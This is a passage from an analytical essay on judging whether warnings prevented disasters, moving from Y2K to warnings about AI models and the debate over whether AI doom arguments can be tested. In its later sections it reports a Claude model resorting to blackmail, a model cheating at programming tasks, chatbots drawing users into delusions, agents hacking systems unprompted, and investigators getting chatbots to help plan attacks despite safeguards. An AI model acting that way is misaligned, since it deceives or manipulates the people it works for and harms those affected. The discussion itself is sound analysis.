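Some Y2K failures could occur before 2000. In *The Millennium Bug*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working at a bank in 1986 when his manager noticed that its new software would begin to fail 180 days before the end of 1999, when customers opened 180-day deposits that would mature in 2000.

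Engineers worried most about failures that would spread. A wrong date in one company's records could corrupt those of its suppliers and customers. Backup systems were little help if they ran the same software, since they would fail at the same moment. The electricity and telephone networks relied on each other. There were also billions of embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, medical equipment and factory machinery, and nobody knew at first which of them used the date.

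### What people forecast and what they spent

The consulting firm Gartner expected about 40 percent of companies worldwide to suffer a failure in a critical system, Computerworld reported. Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely* gives the figure as two thirds for Russia, China, India and several other places. The research firm Forrester predicted serious failures at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Some survivalists and religious writers expected the end of modern society.

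Anderson gave unusually clear probabilities in July 1998. He put the chance of serious disruption across Britain at 5 percent, and of lesser disruption, such as local power or water failures, at 15 percent. He gave a 60 percent chance that business failures abroad would cause trouble in Britain, and a 20 percent chance that the economy would suffer no measurable damage.

Cost estimates vary because organisations counted the cost differently, and some included equipment they would soon have bought anyway. Thomas gives $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide but warns that the evidence is poor. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts the worldwide total at nearly £400 billion, just over $600 billion at the time. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending at about $100 billion.

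### What went wrong

The worst known harm came from a laboratory computer system in nine British hospitals. From January 2000, it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test. Women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Three dialysis machines also stopped in Egyptian hospitals, and an X-ray machine failed in Norway.

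Monitoring systems failed in several countries. Systems that warn pilots of dangerous winds stopped at several American airports, and technicians restored the last one in just over two hours. The Pentagon couldn't process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty Y2K repair. The Senate committee lists minor problems in non-safety systems at seven nuclear power plants, as well as a failure in Ukraine that cut power generation by 45 percent. Thomas reports 15 reactor shutdowns, but the news page he relied on has since disappeared, and the committee's list describes mostly smaller faults.

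Many other failures were just a nuisance. A court in South Korea summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900, and a New York video shop charged a customer $91,250 for a film that was supposedly a century overdue.

Nobody has a complete count of the failures caused by the bug. The committee points out that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. Deseret News reported that Bennett told the Senate people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. The committee's list may also include failures the bug didn't cause, because the committee could not confirm the cause of every one. But people would have noticed a long blackout or a collapse of the banking system, and neither happened.

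### Credit for a quiet New Year

The prevention defence is the reply that a predicted harm did not occur because people acted on the warning. The Senate committee took this view of Y2K in the United States. It judged the spending necessary because the evidence from 1998 and early 1999 showed a real threat and the consequences of doing nothing were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". That is partly a judgement about what was prudent at the time, and it could be right even if doing nothing would not have led to disaster.

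In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He accepts that some critical systems needed repair in advance, but for the rest he recommends "fix on failure", which means fixing faults only after they appear, as people do with most software. He blames the overspending on lopsided incentives. Managers who ignored the bug risked a lawsuit if anything broke, while those who overspent could always say that the repairs had prevented failures.

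A quiet New Year in a well-prepared country can't settle this dispute, because both sides expected it. Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that unrepaired computers would have caused serious disruption. If the chance of a quiet New Year in such a country was 95 percent assuming the claim is true and 99 percent assuming it is false, their estimate should fall only from 50 to 49 percent. A country that repaired almost nothing provides a much better test. If the chance of a quiet New Year there was only 20 percent assuming the claim is true, and still 99 percent assuming it is false, the estimate should fall from 50 to 17 percent.

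### Countries and firms that did less

Italy is the usual example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. That September, the U.S. Senate committee was worried about Italy's water, electricity, airports and hospitals, and about nuclear plants in Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*.

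The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared countries by their 1999 spending per telephone line, using telephones as a rough guide to the number of computers. The table shows this index beside examples of the failures the Senate committee listed.

| Country | Spending per line, 1999 | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | $318 | Dialysis equipment, cash registers, internet banking |
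| United States | $195 | Medicare payments, credit card billing, a spy satellite system |
| Italy | $97 | Court records, medical equipment, telephone billing |
| Venezuela | $38 | A laboratory analyser, an aluminium plant's temperature monitor |
| Bulgaria | $2 | Internet servers |

Italy did prepare, but less than the United States. The gap was probably wider than these figures show, because much of the American spending came before 1999. The full $100 billion comes to about $580 per American telephone line. Bulgaria is a stronger case for the sceptics because it spent almost nothing by this measure, though its list may be short partly because fewer people were looking.

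Russia also avoided the failures that Gartner had forecast. The committee's list includes a failed boiler pump that left 8,900 people in the far east without heat in January, faults in telephone switches, and malfunctions in a nuclear plant's management system. The loss of heat was serious for those affected, but there was no national breakdown.

South Korea's quiet New Year is weaker evidence of what happens without repairs than people often assume. Anderson had heard that Korean companies were doing nothing while British firms with similar equipment spent hundreds of millions of pounds, and he concluded that "they could not both be right". But Gartner later ranked South Korea as better prepared than Japan.

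Small firms and schools provide another comparison within the same countries. Many did little to prepare, and Quiggin reports that they had few problems when they reopened in January. The American government's Y2K council replied that small firms tend not to report faults they fix quickly. It added that more than 70 percent of companies in surveys taken before January 2000 had already had Y2K faults, almost all without the public noticing. Quiggin answers that this describes a successful use of "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only once they fail.

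Anderson had reached a similar conclusion three weeks before 2000 began. Cambridge University, with more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, had checked everything from building alarms to hospital equipment. Its staff found no fault that would have seriously harmed the university's work even if they had left it unfixed until January. For example, if an electronic door system failed, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. By then Anderson thought small businesses that had done nothing were acting quite rationally.

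### Replies to the comparison

Engineers answer that the unprepared countries benefited from work done elsewhere. Manufacturers corrected their products for all their customers, and multinational companies repaired their factories abroad. Anderson's survey supports this, because the makers of the university's expensive equipment, such as scanners, supplied patches in time. An Italian hospital with the same scanner could presumably get the same patch. If suppliers did the essential work, British spending and Korean inaction could both have been reasonable.

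Quiggin objects that the original warnings called for checking vast numbers of individual devices. If patches from suppliers were enough, that advice was wrong, and Australia could have saved money by copying Italy. But somebody had to pay for the patches, and suppliers might have been slower to write them if every customer had waited.

People could have partly checked this reply beforehand by asking suppliers what they had fixed, but the answers were often useless. Anderson describes letters, apparently written by lawyers, that expressed confidence in a product without promising anything.

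Countries that started late could also do the same work faster and for less money. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents as software for finding the faults improved. Many of these countries set their computers' clocks back, which avoided the immediate failure and left the permanent repair for later.

This was visible before 1 January 2000. Gartner was already describing "tremendous progress in 1999", as Computerworld reported, and from September the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted few, if any, serious disruptions. But in November a British body, Taskforce 2000, was still advising travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year.

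Another reply is that some countries depended less on computers. The CFO applied this to Russia and eastern Europe, whose people were also more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepts the argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since old programs were the most likely to use two-digit years.

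The number of telephones gave a rough measure of this dependence before 2000. Forecasters knew much less about how far other countries had automated their power stations, as the Senate committee admitted afterwards. Some officials questioned the forecasts at the time. According to The Canberra Times, the Australian Treasury was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risk.

These replies weaken the comparison considerably. If shared patches and cheaper tools raised an unprepared country's chance of having few failures from 20 to 70 percent, the estimate in the earlier example should fall from 50 to 41 percent, not to 17. But anyone who uses the 70 percent figure after the event should also have used it before, and it would not have supported a forecast of widespread failures in countries such as Italy.

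### A real fault and a forecast of collapse

The fault was certainly real, because engineers found it before the date. When a Swedish nuclear utility tested its reactor's computers by setting them to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. The British Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

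A forecast of social breakdown also assumes that enough critical systems will fail at about the same time, that the failures will spread, and that people will be unable to work around them. As with Newton's law and the unseen planets, evidence for one part of a theory does not automatically support the rest.

Tests on embedded systems show how large the gap could be between the feared disaster and the actual faults. The food company Kraft examined 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10 percent used dates. Of those, 4 percent, or about three controllers, had a problem. Kraft treated these faults as critical because a production line that undercooks food is dangerous, but three faulty controllers at one company fall far short of a national emergency.

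In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the figure to 0.001 percent. Thomas quotes an estimate of 7 billion embedded systems, so the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to about 70,000. Even before midnight, this should have greatly reduced the fear of breakdown, but it gave no reason to doubt the faults that engineers had found in financial software.

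Earlier evidence also suggested that businesses could survive without their computers. Companies selling disaster recovery services had long claimed that the average firm would soon fail if it lost its computers. In the early 1990s, a bomb in the Bishopsgate area of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and some banks could not reach their data for days. Anderson notes that no firm was reported to have gone out of business.

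Quiggin places more weight on the lack of serious problems in 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of the failures would come that year, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000. Since Quiggin knew of no critical failures in 1999, he argued that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The absence of failures in 1999 is strong evidence against a large number in total. If ten critical systems were going to fail, and each had a 35 percent chance of failing in 1999, the chance of seeing no failures that year would be about 1 percent. With two such systems it would be 42 percent, so a few failures could easily still have come in 2000.

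The argument is weaker for embedded systems, because Gartner expected their failures to cluster at midnight on 31 December. The chip tests were better evidence about those systems than an uneventful year.

Defenders sometimes cited the real fault as evidence for the larger forecast. Shortly after the date, John Koskinen, who had led the American government's effort, said that without the work of the previous two years "the world as we knew it would end". Thomas, who is more careful, thinks the repairs prevented many failures and were a major success, but admits that people had exaggerated the threat and that systems depended on one another less than engineers had feared.

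Neither side has changed its view much since. Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog essay written 25 years after the event, concedes that the repairs were a success for programmers in large organisations. He still thinks the same approach wasted a great deal of other people's money.

### How to test a prevention defence

Anyone who says a warning prevented a disaster should be able to identify the action that prevented it. For Y2K this is easy, since programmers rewrote date calculations and manufacturers issued patches. Paul Ehrlich's defenders had more trouble, because India was importing the new wheat before *The Population Bomb* appeared.

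People who claim that a disaster was prevented should also show that the preventive work addressed the hazard. Spending is poor evidence, because some of the money went on checking equipment that had no clock. Much better evidence is a system that failed when engineers moved its date forward and worked after they repaired it.

The last step is to check what happened where people did not act. Countries are hard to compare because fixes crossed borders, but the Senate committee's list includes some clearer cases. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had not upgraded its accounting program lost access to all its accounts. The British screening error is another such case, and it shows that "fix on failure" works only if somebody notices the failure.

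These cases support the claim that Y2K repairs prevented billing errors, lost records and some serious medical harm. Thousands of organisations made such repairs, so the total damage avoided may have been large. No comparable case supports the claim that the repairs prevented the collapse of society.

When every real system has the protection, people can safely create an unprotected case to observe, as Chrysler did when it moved the clocks forward in a plant it had not yet repaired. An AI company that credits its safeguards for an uneventful release could likewise test the model without them.

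## Warnings about earlier AI models, from GPT-2 to 2026

Several public warnings about particular AI models are now old enough to compare with what happened. The best known concern the text generator GPT-2, the models that came after GPT-4, the use of AI to make biological weapons, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in the 2024 elections. The warnings differ in strength, though critics often cite them together as a string of false alarms. A statement that something "will" happen is more likely to be wrong than a statement that it "could", and a company that writes "we cannot rule it out" is mostly describing the limits of its own tests.

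### GPT-2 and the six-month pause

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a version 8 percent of its size, as MIT Technology Review reported. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives fear of malicious use as the reason. OpenAI wrote that it could "also imagine" people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It said of the limited release that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and it knew that other groups could reproduce the model. These warnings were about what could happen. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) made a bolder claim, predicting that the problems of large models "are going to grow, rather than diminish, over time".

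OpenAI published the full model that November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admits that the company could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda, though OpenAI found no sign of anyone doing so. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The half-size version, which was already public, scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

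Those nine uneventful months are weaker evidence than they seem, because the public did not yet have the full model. In hindsight, GPT-2 itself seems to have been mostly harmless. But OpenAI was right that the problems would grow, since people have misused later models in most of the ways its researchers imagined.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said such technology "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", but did not predict that the next model would cause a disaster. It raised the worst dangers as questions, such as whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. It also said that AI "will cause" dramatic economic and political disruptions, without giving a date.

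The laboratories trained far more powerful systems without pausing, and people are still in control. This doesn't refute the letter, because asking for a precaution is different from forecasting what will happen without it. But the letter proposed stopping at GPT-4, and more than three years without a catastrophe make that point look less well chosen. Anyone who gave the generation after GPT-4 a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic should now put that figure close to zero, though they can still think six months of safety work would have been worthwhile.

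### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Forecasts about the 2024 elections were more definite. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked false information as the most severe short-term global risk. It predicted that over the next two years the problem "will present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process", but said only that false information "may" radically disrupt elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence, quotes a stronger prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

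In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examine all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED had collected from that year's elections. They conclude that 39 were not meant to deceive anyone. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. The other 39 were deceptive, but making similar content without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. American fact-checkers found "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or actors, seven times as often as AI fakes.

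The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 AI fakes that spread widely in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. The American campaign had far more, but the institute called the volume "still relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

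In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell, a researcher at the institute, told a British parliamentary committee that there was no conclusive evidence that deepfakes had meaningfully affected election results. One reason was that people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with the message. He also described other harms, including fake pornography that distressed female politicians.

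The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation, found more cause for concern. IPIE (2025) recorded AI incidents in 80 percent of the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024, and classed 69 percent of the incidents as harmful. This is compatible with the other findings, because a fake can smear a candidate without changing who wins. IPIE concedes that the effect on any particular election is hard to measure, and nobody has shown that AI fakes decided an election.

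Law enforcement may deserve part of the credit. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received a phone message that copied President Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote. Poynter (2024) reports that the message took 20 minutes and one dollar to make. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic.

One quiet year doesn't settle the matter, as IFES's *Brave New Ballot* argues. The Alan Turing Institute found more sophisticated fakes in the 2025 elections, along with attempts to reduce turnout. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a further increase in the United States. However, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false information was already easy to produce and that getting people to see and believe it is hard, so their view never relied on deepfakes being rare. Elections with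 many more deepfakes are therefore a better test of it than 2024 was.

### Biological weapons and computer attacks

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned the US Senate about AI and biological attacks in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would be able to supply all the missing expertise for a large attack, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The warning was about what AI could do, and its deadline passed in July 2026.

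Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) examined the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Seventeen people posed as bioterrorists and questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one without. The version without safeguards was far more willing to help, but nobody obtained enough information to succeed in the one to three hours available. The researchers still concluded that releasing future, more capable models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities" needed for biological weapons. Their experiment can't support such a confident forecast, partly because it had no comparison group using only the internet.

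*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 4 of 77 novices with access to AI completed a core series of virology tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. AI may have helped with one task, growing cells. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at it, compared with 63 percent of those without. The trial counts against the idea that the models of 2025 could turn beginners into virologists. But so few people in either group completed the core series that AI could have made success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

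Models have also improved since then. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that models answered biology questions better but still struggled to complete a longer design task.

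The wording "cannot rule out" comes from the safeguards introduced in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including software that screens conversations and blocks dangerous biological content. Anthropic had not established that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but its tests could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, also without definitive evidence of the danger.

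A year without an attack is weak evidence about whether those decisions were right. Better tests could provide stronger evidence, but ruling out an effect is hard. The laboratory trial's 153 participants were too few to exclude a large one. A company that waits for certainty could call every result inconclusive and keep its safeguards forever. It can avoid this by stating in advance which trial result would persuade it to relax them.

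Safeguards also make a year without an attack less informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the best models could guide a novice through a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that, if the models could do this, the chance of such an attack in a given year would be 20 percent without safeguards and 2 percent with them. A year without an attack would then lower the estimate from 50 to 44 percent if the models had no safeguards, but only to 49.5 percent if they did.

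Real safeguards are weaker than that. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that American federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan attacks. Weaker safeguards make the absence of attacks more informative. If safeguards only halve the risk, the year without attacks lowers the estimate to 47 percent.

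The companies can at least name something they prevented, which is the first step in showing that a warning helped avert harm. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that no law required the company to act. But these users were scientists, whereas the main fear was that AI would help people without training. Blocking their research also doesn't show that an attack would have followed.

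Open-weight models let us see what happens when users can remove a model's safeguards. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of removing Llama 2's safeguards at about $200, so developers can't rely on safeguards once a model is public. Open-weight models have improved greatly since 2023, and no known mass-casualty biological attack has followed. This is evidence about the risk from models at their current level, but weaker evidence about the strongest guarded models, which are more capable. The absence of an attack could mean that open-weight models aren't capable enough, or that very few people want to carry one out. If an open-weight model does turn out to be dangerous, nobody can recall it after thousands of people have downloaded it.

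More has happened with computer attacks. In 2023 Amodei only suspected that "similar misuse may be possible" in this area. By September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked people from using its models for cyberattacks and surveillance, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). AI agents had also hacked systems on their own initiative. So the warning that AI could be misused for computer attacks has come true, though at a scale far below catastrophe.

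### Two charges of crying wolf

Some critics argue that people have feared every new technology. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo has said that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers were alarmed in the 1880s when overhead electric wires killed people. But these were fears of local harm, and the fear of the wires was justified. A closer precedent is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that a 2008 lawsuit claimed would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists had studied that danger and agreed that there was none, whereas AI researchers have not reached such an agreement about AI.

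A more specific charge is that AI safety advocates have already been wrong. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that people are starting to discount their warnings because companies keep releasing new systems and the world doesn't end. The wording of the warnings gives this charge only limited support.

| Warning | Wording | Deadline | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Could | None | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
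| Pause letter, 2023 | Could; "will" for disruption | None | No catastrophe |
| Expertise for a biological attack, 2023 | Could, without safeguards | Mid-2026 | No clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models |
| Open-weight models and biology, 2023 | Will | None | No known mass-casualty attack |
| Election disinformation, 2024 | Will be a major challenge; may disrupt | Early 2026 | Many fakes, no election known to have turned on them |
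| Biology safeguards, 2025 | Cannot rule out | None | Unresolved |

Only the election warning used "will" and gave a date that has passed, and it came from the World Economic Forum, which is not an AI safety group. Some bolder claims concern dates still to come, such as Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 and argues that years of such talk have mainly made AI companies richer. He may be right about the effect, but that has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

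Safety advocates are easier to criticise for the thresholds they have proposed. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, recommended strict controls on models trained with at least 10^23 calculations, arguing that they might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Llama 2 had already passed that level. The organisation set the threshold too low, although it was indicating where it thought the danger might begin, not making a prediction.

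Defenders of the warnings reply that one uneventful outcome can't refute a claim that harm "could" happen, just as one arms delivery to Ukraine without a nuclear launch was barely evidence against a 2 percent risk of one. If "could" means a 5 percent chance, someone who gave the warning a 50 percent chance of being right would lower that only to 49 percent after an uneventful outcome.

An uneventful release barely weakens a warning about a small risk, but it doesn't support the warning either. If the harm does come, a person who said only that it "could" deserves little credit, since the word is as vague as the "might happen" that Tetlock criticised. The small reductions also add up. If 20 independent warnings of 5 percent each pass without harm, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.95^20, or 0.36, which lowers even odds that the warnings were right to 26 percent. After 60, the figure is 4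 percent. Warnings about successive AI models are not independent, so the real decline is slower. But anyone who keeps issuing such warnings without one coming true should eventually conclude that 5 percent was too high.

### From past false alarms to this one

The blogger Scott Alexander objects to treating earlier false alarms as evidence against a current warning. He argues that naming one groundless fear, such as an old panic about coffee, shows only that some fears are groundless, which everybody knew. People have also worried too little about real dangers, including tobacco and leaded petrol. A critic therefore needs evidence that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and a hand-picked example is hardly evidence of that.

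Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the possibility of releasing atomic energy. This example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong about AI.

Alexander's objection works against single examples but is weaker against a reference class, a group of similar past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The best candidate is the series of alarms about fake media. Kapoor and Narayanan trace it back to a 1912 bill in the US Congress that would have restricted photo retouching. Similar fears returned with GPT-2 in 2019, the 2020 US election, Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and AI photo editing on phones in 2024. *Don't Panic Yet* calls this pattern a "Sisyphean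 cycle of technology panics", a term from the psychologist Amy Orben.

A formula by Laplace estimates the chance that the next alarm in a series will come true. It adds one to the number that came true and divides by the total number plus two. If none of five alarms came true, the result is 1/7, or about 14 percent. Reaching 1 percent would take 98 false alarms in a row. The formula assumes that every rate of true alarms was equally likely at the start, so a sceptic with good reasons could start with a lower estimate. But a handful of false alarms can't justify near certainty that the next one will be false, especially when the danger is as serious as extinction.

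The case for this reference class depends more on why the warnings were wrong than on how many there were. Changing people's votes is hard. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Kapoor and Narayanan used a similar argument before the 2024 elections to predict that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, and they deserve credit because that forecast could have been wrong.

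Voters' resistance to persuasion does not protect against a stolen password or a virus. To apply the record of election alarms to AI catastrophe, a critic would therefore have to show that both warnings depend on the same doubtful step.

People who gave the warnings seem to have overestimated how much harm better access to information would cause, both in the elections and in the laboratory trial. False information was plentiful in the elections, but attention and trust were scarce. Novices in the laboratory trial had plenty of information but still struggled to do the work. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which a chatbot's advice is enough to produce a disaster, but a weaker reason to doubt Carlsmith's argument, which concerns systems that make and carry out plans themselves.

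## Well-behaved chatbots and the charge that AI doom cannot be tested

Some critics say that no evidence could ever count against the argument that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin their essay by noting that people accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They have a stake in the answer, but their argument deserves a reply on its merits.

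### The charge

Yudkowsky and Soares believe training gives an AI preferences nobody chose. Evolution shaped humans to have children, and humans ended up loving ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They argue that a mature AI's preferences would likewise be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Once such an AI became more powerful than people, it would kill them as a side effect of pursuing whatever it wanted.

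Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about weaker systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They also think the theory's most natural prediction has failed, because millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. According to the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and then insisted that their theory had always allowed for both.

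The two complaints conflict, because if friendly chatbots count against the theory, it is testable. Both complaints can be fair only if Yudkowsky and Soares loosened the theory after the chatbots appeared, so it matters what they wrote beforehand.

The book's online appendix offers as evidence six kinds of misbehaviour by existing systems, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated at programming tasks, and chatbots that drew users into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what they would expect if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human vices, so these examples suggest human drives instead. They add that such behaviour is rare.

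The list does little to distinguish between these two explanations, because a model that learned from human writing could imitate human vices whatever its deeper goals were. The list is better evidence against the idea that developers can easily make AI nice. A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay adds that drives don't need to be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman abilities would also be a threat.

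### Why good behaviour may prove little

Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Developers train a chatbot until it says it is friendly, so the statement is weak evidence about its motives. Many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role in ordinary conversations, and Yudkowsky and Soares think most of those goals would turn out badly if a much more powerful AI pursued them.

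Barnett and colleagues reply that people could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people know from long experience that almost no coworkers are poisoners, while the starting probability that an AI is dangerous is in dispute. Developers also train chatbots by rewarding good behavior and correcting bad behavior, and nobody has trained the coworker that way.

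Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has goals that would be dangerous if it gained power. If training makes a polite answer 99 percent likely from a safe model and 98 percent likely from a dangerous one, a polite conversation lowers that estimate only to 49.7 percent. A thousand such conversations aren't independent tests, because the same training produces all of them. If they were independent, they would almost prove the model safe. Daily use by millions of people is therefore good evidence that today's models aren't carelessly pursuing dangerous goals, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it could gain power.

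Barnett and colleagues justify a low starting probability by attacking the comparison with evolution. Natural selection works only on genes, which hold very little information compared with a brain, and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's internal settings directly, in small steps that reduce its errors. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel. They argue that "you do get what you train for", because a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

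This is a good reason to expect a trained system to do what its trainers reward. It is a weaker reason to expect this in situations unlike those in training, where two goals that earned the same rewards could lead to different actions.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the largest of these gaps lies between when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and when it could. Engineers can test their methods only before AI becomes that capable, but the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try". Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change will be so abrupt. They compare a future AI to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when developers could find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

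Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about enslaved dragons that would roast their owners once they matured, however slowly they grew. The critics object that nobody knows how real dragons would develop. But the story does identify an assumption behind the Microsoft comparison. A gradual transition helps only if the dangerous behaviour appears early and the developers' corrections still work on stronger systems.

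### What the older writings expected

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. Specifying values means having a function people can use to evaluate how good or bad any outcome is. An AI that merely understands values doesn't provide this, since it might lie or say nothing. Barnett denies making the claim, which critics sometimes make, that MIRI's researchers expected AI to misunderstand human values and changed their story when GPT-4 understood them quite well.

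Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected an advanced AI to understand people. But he argues that MIRI also thought specifying values would be hard, apart from the problem of making an AI care about them. Because GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what its users meant, he thinks specification proved easier than MIRI had suggested. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anything. He also offered to bet that AI would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

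The oldest important passage is a parable in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he has a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about any result he can describe to it. It doesn't accept English, so he tells it to increase his mother's distance from the centre of the building, and a gas explosion hurls her body into the air. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

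In 2024 he added a note complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay. He wrote that the device isn't an AI, and that the point was how much information an AI's goals would have to contain, not what an AI would fail to understand. He is right that the parable doesn't predict misunderstanding. But its disaster results from a badly specified goal, so the parable supports Barnett's narrower claim.

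Another essay, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), contains strong evidence for both sides. In it, he criticised a proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard to have machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their values. Yudkowsky objected that any set of examples fits a vast number of concepts. An AI shown photographs of smiles might also count microscopic smiley faces made of molecules as smiles, and then fill the galaxy with them.

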